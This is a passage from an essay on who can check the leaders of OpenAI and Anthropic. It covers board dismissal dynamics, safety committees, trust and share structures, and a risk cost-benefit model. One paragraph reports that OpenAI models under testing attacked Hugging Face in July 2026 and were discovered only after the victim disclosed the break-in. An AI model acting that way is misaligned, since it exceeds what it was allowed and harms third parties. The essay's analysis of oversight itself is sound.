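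The circumstances of the review make this worse. Altman testified that he would return only if the old board left and was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". According to California Insider, Molo also questioned him about vetting the new board's members with Nadella's approval. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. But both had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should have stayed dismissed would have undone that deal.

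### Why the decision collapsed

Many people think the dismissal failed because the board explained it badly. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples, so employees had to guess at the reasons. Publishing examples might have exposed the colleagues who had supplied them, and Sutskever was worried about leaks. But the directors had time to prepare an account that protected their sources, and they could at least have given one to Murati before announcing that she was in charge.

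A better explanation might not have made the dismissal last. Murati had provided much of the evidence herself, and she still wanted Altman to stay. Other executives might have reacted the same way. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, which suggests the board had badly misjudged the people it needed to persuade.

Employees also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Employees with most of their savings in OpenAI shares had an obvious reason to want Altman back. But not everyone signed for the money. Some admired Altman, some thought the board had behaved outrageously, and some probably signed because everyone around them was signing. Sutskever said he wasn't worried about losing his own equity, and testified that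 he didn't want OpenAI "to be destroyed".

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. Someone who resigns alone has to find a new job and gives up the projects and colleagues they care about. Nadella's offer let OpenAI's researchers leave together for a company that already supplied their computing power and had rights to much of their technology. If they had left, the directors would have kept control of OpenAI but lost most of the people who made it valuable.

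Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. According to Wang, he testified that Microsoft wanted to stabilise OpenAI, asked the board for clarity and prepared to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Both accounts could be true, because Nadella didn't need to demand anything once Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

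The simplest explanation comes from Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, who wrote in Fortune that the board's charter conflicted with what investors wanted, and "The capital won." He is mostly right, but investors don't always side with the chief executive. If the board had shown that Altman had stolen money, Microsoft would be unlikely to have offered him a research group. Investors and staff could back him because the complaints they knew of were the sort that people tolerate from a successful boss.

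The directors didn't legally need strong reasons to dismiss Altman, but the weakness of the ones they published still mattered. When staff can leave, a board has to persuade enough of them that its reasons justify the disruption. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was probably the biggest cause of the reversal, because without it the directors might have had weeks to make their case. They had prepared so little, though, that they might not have used the time well.

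### Was the board the problem?

Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm was one of the first to invest in OpenAI's commercial arm, blamed the directors. In The Information that November, he argued that they had misapplied effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that their mistake could have delayed AI's enormous benefits to the world. On this view, the reversal was a success because investors and employees had rescued a valuable company from a few inexperienced directors with too much power.

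By Sutskever's own account, the directors were inexperienced and the process was rushed. They gave Altman no chance to answer the accusations and had no settled plan for running the company without him. Within about a day they were discussing whether to hand OpenAI's leadership to a competitor. Toner had also recently published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, which Sutskever thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. The episode is a strong example for people who worry that directors charged with protecting a company's mission will overreach.

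Khosla's explanation of the directors' motives is less convincing. He attributed the dismissal to fear of AI, but WilmerHale found that safety concerns were not behind it. Sutskever's complaints were mainly about honesty and management. D'Angelo, who also voted to remove Altman, was acceptable enough to everyone to stay on the new board. Khosla was also defending his own investment, though that doesn't make him wrong.

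He also doesn't say what a more competent board should have done with the same evidence. It might have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's document, put the allegations to Altman and kept a written record. If the allegations had held up, it would still have had to decide whether to dismiss a popular chief executive whose employees could all quit. Experience would have helped the board prepare, but the researchers would still have been free to leave.

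### The structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, leaving the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the promises OpenAI made in return for the state agreeing not to object.

The foundation's power over the commercial company's directors comes from a special class of shares. In the memorandum, the foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors, but the word is not applied to its power to remove them. Investors need the foundation's consent to create new shares that carry a vote on directors, except in a few cases such as acquisitions. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its right to appoint directors.

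On paper, this is strong protection. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the change, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. However, nearly all of the foundation's directors are also directors of the company they are supposed to oversee. They must take annual training on their duties to each body, but they would still be reviewing their own decisions.

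Altman sits on both boards. Molo asked him at the trial whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for some time, then said he had "no present intent of doing so."

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is one exception to the overlap because he serves only on the foundation's board, where he chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He can attend all the commercial board's meetings and must receive the information its directors get. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, had to be off the commercial board within a year.

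With about two months left, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had not named the second director. It had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, to both boards. Later in September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Having two directors who don't also answer for the company's profits is better than having one, but they are still a small minority.

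### What the safety committee can stop

The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, or require safety measures short of a halt. On safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. This goes further than the balancing that the law requires of public benefit corporations. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the agreement.

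The committee has already used its power. Kolter testified at the trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models these were or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented anything serious. But they do show that directors can slow the company down without provoking a revolt.

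The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The agreement also doesn't define "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether a military contract, for instance, needs the committee's approval.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another limit. The models involved were still in testing, so a power to halt releases could not have stopped them. The committee's remit also covers development, but it can act only on what it knows. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI has not said whether the committee, which is now overseeing the investigation, knew about the earlier warning signs.

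Altman or his delegate still makes the first decision on a release, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this document "remains the foundation" of its approach, but it predates the reorganisation and doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. In August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the break-in and to early evidence that the Astra model might have reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. The rewrite had not appeared by early September, and in mid-November Stokel-Walker still described the same approval rule.

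### The same dismissal today

If several of OpenAI's directors now came to share Sutskever's view of Altman, the commercial company's board could still dismiss him. But the board is larger than the old one, so four votes would probably not be enough, and its members joined or stayed on terms Altman helped set. They aren't necessarily loyal to him, and most have far more experience of large companies than the 2023 directors did. Still, he would no longer face a board where half the members were outsiders he had not helped choose after a crisis.

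Kolter and Christiano could hear the evidence but not vote on the dismissal. If the commercial board refused to act, they could ask the foundation to replace it, but they would have to persuade a foundation board made up mostly of the same people, who would be voting to remove themselves.

The rule that directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security might not help either, because WilmerHale found that the 2023 dismissal was not about safety. If today's directors wanted to dismiss Altman for a lack of candour, his lawyers could argue that this was an ordinary management question, so the board had to weigh the cost to shareholders. The directors could reply that nobody can oversee the safety of a model if the chief executive misleads them about it. That argument seems right, but they would be making it in the middle of a crisis.

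Delay would be expensive, because the foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion and a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $20 billion. By the time of the trial, the company was valued at $852 billion, about ten times the valuation at which staff were hoping to sell their shares in 2023. In 2023 the independent directors could at least say that they had no financial reason to keep the business growing. Today's foundation directors would have to explain to the public why they had put so much charitable money at risk. Ellen Aprill, the scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

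OpenAI's researchers could still leave, and more well-funded rivals could now hire them, including companies founded by Murati and Sutskever. Microsoft probably has less power over the outcome than it did, because OpenAI now buys computing power from several other suppliers. But those suppliers and OpenAI's newer investors have also planned on the company continuing to grow, and many of them would want Altman back if they thought he was essential to that growth.

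A stock market listing would change the pressure on the board again. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Public shareholders would not gain the right to choose directors unless the foundation agreed, but they could sell their shares, and everyone would see the price fall within minutes of the board announcing a dismissal. A listed company would also have to explain a dismissal more carefully than the old board did, which might force directors to prepare properly.

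For a dismissal to last, the board would need a successor who was willing to stay. In 2023 Murati worked to bring Altman back, and Shear lasted about three days. A board could reduce this risk by choosing a replacement in advance, speaking privately to senior researchers and agreeing on a written account of its reasons. But each step makes the chief executive more likely to find out, which Sutskever feared.

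The state attorneys general might make a quick reversal harder. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance, so investors and staff might not be able to push out most of the board over a weekend without the state's knowledge. But neither attorney general can make employees work for a chief executive they don't want.

The safety committee gives directors a way to restrain Altman without dismissing him. Employees don't have to choose between their boss and their board when the committee delays a model, which may be why Kolter met no resistance. But the committee must learn what is wrong with a model before it can order a delay, and it relies on Altman's company for that information.

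## Can Anthropic's trust check its founders?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose a majority of the company's directors, but they don't serve on the board or own shares in the company. At OpenAI, most of the people who could replace the commercial board also sit on it. Dario Amodei should therefore be easier to dismiss than Sam Altman, and much easier than Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

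When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it gave its seven founders a majority of the general shareholder vote. They can't use that majority to choose the trust's directors, but they might be able to use it to help end the trust. The rules for ending the trust therefore matter at least as much as those for electing the board.

### Five kinds of share

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its share structure "novel". Two of the five classes consist of a single share each.

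| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
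| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |

Class F always carries about 1.004 times as many votes as all the Class A shares combined (50.1 divided by 49.9). If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' Class F stock would gain just over a billion votes.

The founders also have ordinary Class A shares, about 240 million each by Lichtenberg's estimate, worth roughly $20 billion per founder at the offer price of $83. These shares probably add about 7 percentage points to the founders' 50.1% of the vote, because around a third of the company is in Class N, which has no votes.

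Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and the buyer can vote them. That would divide the 49.9% among more shares without increasing it.

Shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose in a general vote. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares filled one of those seats on their own, but the founders' votes now decide all three.

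### How seven people use one share

The members of the founders' company are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can decide how to vote the share. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder, isn't a member and has no say in that decision.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the votes attached to their share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, that could happen only if someone abstained. It is more likely in an election with several candidates, or if a founder leaves and the remaining number is even.

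The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Three founders could therefore keep it from lapsing, and if a majority of the remaining members still decided how to vote it, two people would control more than half the general vote. By then, the founders could be old and own very little of Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, each keeps a say in the vote even after giving away 98% of their shares.

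Once the share lapses, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The staggered terms would make little difference to control while the trust still elects four directors, because investors could win only three seats anyway. They would matter if the trust had gone too, because a hostile buyer with most of the shares would then normally need two annual meetings to take over the board. Companies once commonly used staggered boards to fend off takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into authoritarian hands.

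### Who chooses the trustees?

Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, but they don't need its approval.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Like SpaceX, Anthropic is exempt from the stock-exchange rule on independent committees, in Anthropic's case because the trust controls the board. The trust's control therefore legally allows a founder to be among the first to hear about a proposed trustee. Amodei can't veto the choice, but she has time to argue against it.

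Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, used to head the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security, joined in October.

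None of the current trustees made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That's fair, but such a body may suit the job, since trustees mostly choose directors and people who have run large institutions should be good at that. They would need outside help, though, to judge whether Anthropic's account of a dangerous model was right.

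The trustees reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. They don't gain when the share price rises, but a trustee who values the position has some reason not to annoy the colleagues who vote on renewing it.

### If the trustees wanted to replace Amodei

The trustees couldn't dismiss Amodei themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace any who refused. Those four could then outvote the other three at a full meeting. Amodei would lose his job as chief executive but could stay on the board, because the founders control his seat.

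All four of the trust's directors would have to agree, and the trust may not be able to count on having four. Zinner reports that one of its seats requires additional approval, so the trustees might be able to fill only three on their own, too few to outvote the other four directors.

The trust has also left a board seat empty for months. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (the two Amodeis and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi).

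During those months the trust had the right to a majority of the board but didn't have one. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails, so he would have kept his job. If the board had split evenly over a release, he could have cast the deciding vote.

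If the trust did have four willing directors and they dismissed the chief executive, the founders couldn't use their three seats to reverse the decision. But the other six founders could resign with him, and many of the staff might follow, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

Anthropic's employees may also have a legal way to intervene. OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave, but Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust by voting together. Before dismissing Amodei, the trustees would need to know that much of the staff would accept the decision, and they couldn't easily find out without alerting him.

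The same rule could help the trustees. If employees agreed that Amodei had misled the board, the founders couldn't overrule the trust without their support. Trustees with strong evidence would therefore have good reason to show it to staff quickly, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, would add to the pressure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year from 30 September 2026. The listing and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs, so a few bad months wouldn't bankrupt the company. But a long fight that drove away customers or researchers could make the later bills very hard to pay.

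Some of Anthropic's backers also have contracts with conditions. Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google has no vote, but terms like these give the board a reason to avoid anything that would hold back sales, such as changing the chief executive or delaying a model. According to Zinner, Google paid about $10 billion early by buying shares in November, which left $10 billion of conditional financing outstanding.

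### If the founders wanted to end the trust

Press reports before the listing said that shareholders with 85% of the voting power could remove the trust. If that rule survives and counts the founders' share, the founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points from the 49.9% that belongs to Class A:

34.9 / 49.9 ≈ 70%

The founders would need about 70% of the other votes. Their own Class A shares make this somewhat easier. If those shares bring them to about 57%, they need roughly 28 of the remaining 43 percentage points, or 65%. Rijo reports that Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities. But if the threshold is based on all existing votes rather than votes cast, every shareholder who doesn't vote counts as a no.

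If Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support and don't have to persuade outside investors. How hard that would be depends on the exact threshold, since winning over half the staff is much easier than winning over nearly all of them.

Investors would probably vote to keep the trust only if they thought it was good for the share price. Employees know far more about the models, and some joined Anthropic because of its promises on safety. But the founders are their bosses, and many employees own shares too. A staff vote would be better protection than an investor vote only if employees could oppose the founders without risking their careers.

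Another possible obstacle is that, under the charter in force before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust against its will had to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Stokel-Walker says the new structure would be very difficult to change because several parties would have to agree.

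The founders might find it easier to weaken the trust than to abolish it. Abolishing it would need a public vote and would embarrass the company, which has advertised the trust as proof of its good intentions. A founder who wanted less interference could argue for agreeable trustees or give directors an optimistic account of a model's risks, and neither would require an 85% vote.

### If public investors wanted to end it

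Outside investors can't reach 85%, or even an ordinary majority, with 49.9% of the vote, and the founders' own Class A shares reduce the investors' share to about 43%. The prospectus warns buyers that they generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

If the founders deadlocked, investors would have a chance of winning a vote against the trust. The votes attached to the founders' share would split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so if 85% of Class A votes went against the trust, 85% of the total would too. But the founders hold at least an eighth of the Class A votes. Investors would need nearly all the remaining Class A votes if the founders all voted to keep the trust, and fewer if some founders sided with them.

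If the founders' share lapsed, Class A holders would have the whole general vote, and an 85% rule would be difficult but no longer impossible for investors to satisfy. The rule could therefore be useless to investors for decades and then threaten the trust when the founders were no longer there to defend it.

Until then, unhappy investors can sell their shares, or try to sue under the rules for public benefit corporations. A falling share price would hurt employees and make it more expensive to raise money, so directors would notice. But investors could not force the trustees out.

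### Ben & Jerry's and trustees who do too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little. Guardians have no financial incentive to pursue the mission, and founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept this in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* but argue that guardians can also do too much. Guardians don't answer to investors or lose money when a decision goes wrong, so they may do great harm to a company and even to their own cause.

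The two Harvard legal scholars' main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to keep a group of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission". For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements privately.

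In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought selling ice cream there was inconsistent with its mission. Counter-boycotts followed, several American states sold their investments in Unilever, and the two sides sued each other. Unilever's chief executive resigned. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

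The directors had wanted to end Ben & Jerry's sales in certain places, but in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025. Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the guardians both harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their aim.

They think OpenAI's directors did much the same in 2023. Firing Altman nearly destroyed the investors' stake, the directors lost their seats, and some of the company's more safety-minded people later left to start competitors. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

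Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has a better design because a large enough majority of its shareholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They call this a "kill switch". Trustees who know it exists should avoid reckless decisions, and investors can remove them if they don't. Fried and Reiter expect other companies that install guardians to copy it.

The warning about overreach is useful, and the account of Ben & Jerry's is hard to dismiss, but it's at least as reasonable to conclude from it that guardians fail when their practical power falls short of their formal power. The independent directors could start a fight with Unilever but couldn't win it, because Unilever owned the business and went around them. OpenAI's directors had the same problem, since they controlled the company but not the people who worked there. A kill switch reduces both the formal and the practical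 power of guardians.

There are also very few cases. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies whose guardians could override investors, and they count two of those as failures. OpenAI does not fit well as an example of excessive zeal for a mission, because the later investigation found that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal.

The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. If Anthropic's trustees intervened too readily, shareholders would lose money and a more careless rival might gain ground. If they were too timid to stop a catastrophic model, the victims would include people who own no shares. Someone who takes that danger seriously should accept more risk of overreach at Anthropic than at an ice-cream company, though not unlimited risk, since losing ground to a careless rival is also a safety problem.

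### Who holds the kill switch now?

News coverage of Fried and Reiter's paper appeared in June 2026, about five months before the founders got their special share. Fried and Reiter described a switch that investors controlled. If the founders' votes count towards the threshold for using it, investors can no longer use it without the founders' support.

This weakens the argument, but not in every case. If the trustees tried to sell Anthropic's best model to a charity for a dollar, the founders would presumably object as strongly as everyone else, and together they and the investors could reach 85%. The switch still works against a decision that nearly everybody thinks is mad, which is the sort of overreach Fried and Reiter fear most.

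Anthropic's governance no longer protects investors when the founders and trustees agree. If both groups decided to give up $50 billion in revenue to delay a model, shareholders who thought this was too much could only complain or sell. Some people would consider that an advantage of the new structure.

If the trustees objected to something the founders wanted, such as releasing a profitable model before its safeguards were ready, investors might well side with the founders. A coalition led by the people the trust is supposed to supervise could then remove it for trying to do its job. Fried and Reiter value the switch partly because it deters trustees from going too far. If the founders hold most of the votes, it will also deter trustees from challenging them.

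A rule that relied on employees' votes would raise a similar problem. It would protect the trust from impatient investors, but it would also leave employees to decide disputes between the trustees and the people who run the company.

Investors seem less troubled by all this than the theory predicts. Before the listings, Fried told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change its agreement with the attorneys general if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Anthropic then sold the public about $81 billion of shares, not counting the extra shares the banks could buy, on terms that gave buyers almost no influence. The shares closed on Friday at $88.91, above the $83 the buyers had paid. This suggests that a company in Anthropic's position didn't need to give investors a kill switch to attract their money, though they may not like the trust, since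 people will put up with a lot to own part of a company growing that fast.

### Why the founders wanted control

Anthropic's filing describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, presents the LLC as a way to serve the common good while protecting the company's leaders from market forces. Each founder owns only a small stake, so they couldn't have kept control with one vote per share.

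There is a good argument for the founders' share. They have run Anthropic since 2021 and have publicly tied their reputations to safety, which a fund manager who has just bought the stock has not done. Without the founders' share, shareholders who wanted faster releases could campaign for three board seats, pass resolutions and decide whether to accept a takeover offer. With enough support, they might also remove the trust. On this view, the founders' share protects the trust from other shareholders, but not from the founders themselves.

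But Anthropic could have protected the trust without giving the founders a majority. The trust already elected most of the board, so investors couldn't take over the company by winning board elections. Anthropic could have required the trustees' consent to any sale and removed the investors' power to end the trust, or let them use it only after a long delay. The founders would then have had no more power over the trust than other shareholders with the same number of shares. They may have had good reasons to want more power, but protecting the mission from the stock market isn't enough to explain it.

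Popular AI similarly argues that the structure may protect long-term research but leaves judgments about safety and acceptable uses to a small group. The founders could also become less careful after two decades of being rich and hearing that they are indispensable, and the share has no expiry date to force a review. Kevin Frazier, the Texas AI law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that having the founders help choose the first trustees could help preserve the mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

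Secrecy makes these doubts harder to settle. In October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might have obliged the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A company that asks the public to rely on its trustees ought to publish the rules on how they can act and how others can remove them, and Anthropic would lose very little by doing so.

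### What the trustees have done so far

The trustees have used their power to appoint directors. In April 2026 they put Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on the board. He and Liddell, a former White House official, were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, is the lead independent director. None of the three had worked for Anthropic before joining the board, and all have the experience that OpenAI's old board lacked.

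Beyond appointments, the trust's influence is hard to see. The trustees can withhold approval of some risk reports, but only under a company policy that the board can change. If they opposed a change, they would respond by replacing the directors who made it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, though these limits qualify the second claim.

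The pre-listing charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors, but doesn't by itself block the action.

There is no public record of the trustees blocking a release, removing a director or overruling a founder. They may have changed decisions in private, or the founders may never have proposed anything the trustees opposed. The trustees may also have been reluctant to use what power they have, and the months they spent without a fourth director don't suggest much urgency. OpenAI's safety committee looks weaker on paper in several ways, but its chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

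## How does the answer depend on how large AI's impact will be?

Checks on a chief executive have drawbacks even when they work. A committee that delays a model reduces the company's revenue, and a board that dismisses a founder may lose the researchers who came to work for that founder. Whether the checks are still worth having depends on how much harm a bad decision at an AI company could do, and estimates of that harm differ by a factor of thousands.

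### A simple calculation

Suppose a company adopts a stricter standard for its chief executive, for instance by turning down candidates whose honesty is in doubt. Let C be everything this costs, L the loss from a disastrous decision, and Δp the amount by which the standard lowers the chance of one. The standard is worth its cost if

Δp × L > C

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on L. Suppose the standard costs $50 billion, mostly in lost revenue, and lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected benefit is $1 billion, far less than the standard costs. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the expected benefit is $100 billion, twice what the standard costs.

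Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened, so it is easier to ask how big the change would have to be to affect the answer.

| Loss from the disaster | Benefit of a 0.1-point fall in risk | Fall in risk that would justify $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | 10 points |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 5 points |
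| $10 trillion | $10 billion | 0.5 points |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | 0.05 points |
| $3,400 trillion | $3.4 trillion | about 0.0015 points |

A loss of $500 billion would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework. The bottom row is roughly the loss if everyone in the United States died, with each life valued at $10 million. American policymakers use that value, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). The $10 trillion row corresponds to the deaths of about 0.3% of Americans, which is the size of the risk the country faced from Covid-19. Jones estimates that the country gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to that risk.

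Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, about $300 billion for the United States, would be justified in most of the scenarios he models. He reaches this result without placing any value on future generations. That matters because, as Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, an argument that counts everyone who might ever live would require governments to reduce extinction risk even if it meant extreme sacrifices for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

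A company would still have to weigh a stricter standard for executives against other uses of the money. If $50 billion of safety research would lower the risk by more, the company should fund the research instead.

But a chief executive makes more than one dangerous decision. If the standard lowered the risk of disaster by 0.1 percentage points on each of ten major decisions a year for five years, the expected benefit would be about $50 billion, even if a disaster cost only $1 trillion. Someone who expects many chances of a moderate disaster can therefore agree with someone who fears a single enormous one.

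### Higher stakes raise the costs too

The calculation's worst flaw is that it keeps C fixed while L grows. An AI system powerful enough to do $100 trillion of damage could probably also do a great deal of good, so delaying it would forgo more benefit. An exceptional founder would also be worth more if they could find a way to build the system safely that a less talented replacement would miss.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his earlier suggestion that AI might make the economy grow by 10–20% a year. World output is about $120 trillion. If AI raised growth from 3% to 10%, delaying the whole process by a month would leave output about 0.6% lower than without the delay, a loss of some $700 billion in the first year, with further losses later. To offset the first-year loss alone, the delay would have to lower the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by 0.7 percentage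 points.

This can go into the calculation. Let S be the size of AI's impact, so that a disaster would cost aS and the benefits of AI are worth bS. If the standard gives up a fraction d of the benefits, it is worth adopting when

S × (aΔp − bd) > C

A larger impact strengthens the case for the standard if the part in brackets is positive, and the case against it if that part is negative. The size of the stakes alone therefore doesn't settle whether the standard is a good idea. When a disaster would do as much harm as the benefits would do good, the standard is worthwhile only if it removes more percentage points of risk than it gives up in percentage points of benefit.

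Delay usually only postpones AI's benefits, though, while extinction is permanent. The exception is people who die waiting for a cure, and there could be many of them. A delay at one company also doesn't hold up the whole world, because its rivals keep selling similar models. But if those models could cause the same disaster, the company's caution does less to prevent it.

### Rivals and successors

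A stricter standard could even raise the risk. Suppose a company leads the field, and the standard lowers its own chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.9%. The standard also slows the company down, so there is a 5% chance that it loses the lead to a rival whose chance of causing a disaster is 3%. These numbers are invented too. The overall chance becomes

0.95 × 0.9% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 1.005%

which is slightly worse than before. The result depends on the rival being much more dangerous, however. If the rival's chance is 1%, the overall chance falls to about 0.9% and nearly all the gain survives. Every company is inclined to think its rivals are the reckless ones, and they can't all be right.

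In September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies said that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) accepts what they said. A law that applied to every company would remove most of the difficulty of slowing down alone within one country, but not between countries. Governments have sometimes dealt with this kind of problem between countries too, as in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

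The American government currently opposes a slowdown. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. Their leaders then signed a commitment at the White House that seems to let the companies meet to set safety standards, but the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several of the companies. A chief executive who wants to agree on limits with competitors has to consider whether the agreement will be used as evidence against the company.

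Replacing a chief executive can also go wrong. If a better successor would lower the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points and a worse one would raise it by 0.3, directors who choose well two times in three would lower the risk by 0.1 points on average. Directors who choose well only 40% of the time would raise it by 0.06 points. The expected cost of that increase is $0.6 billion if the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and $60 billion if it would cost $100 trillion. Higher stakes therefore increase both the benefit of a good board and the harm from a poor one. They also strengthen the case for measures that would help whoever was in charge, such as outside tests, over measures that require directors to guess which of two people is wiser.

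### If institutions set the pace

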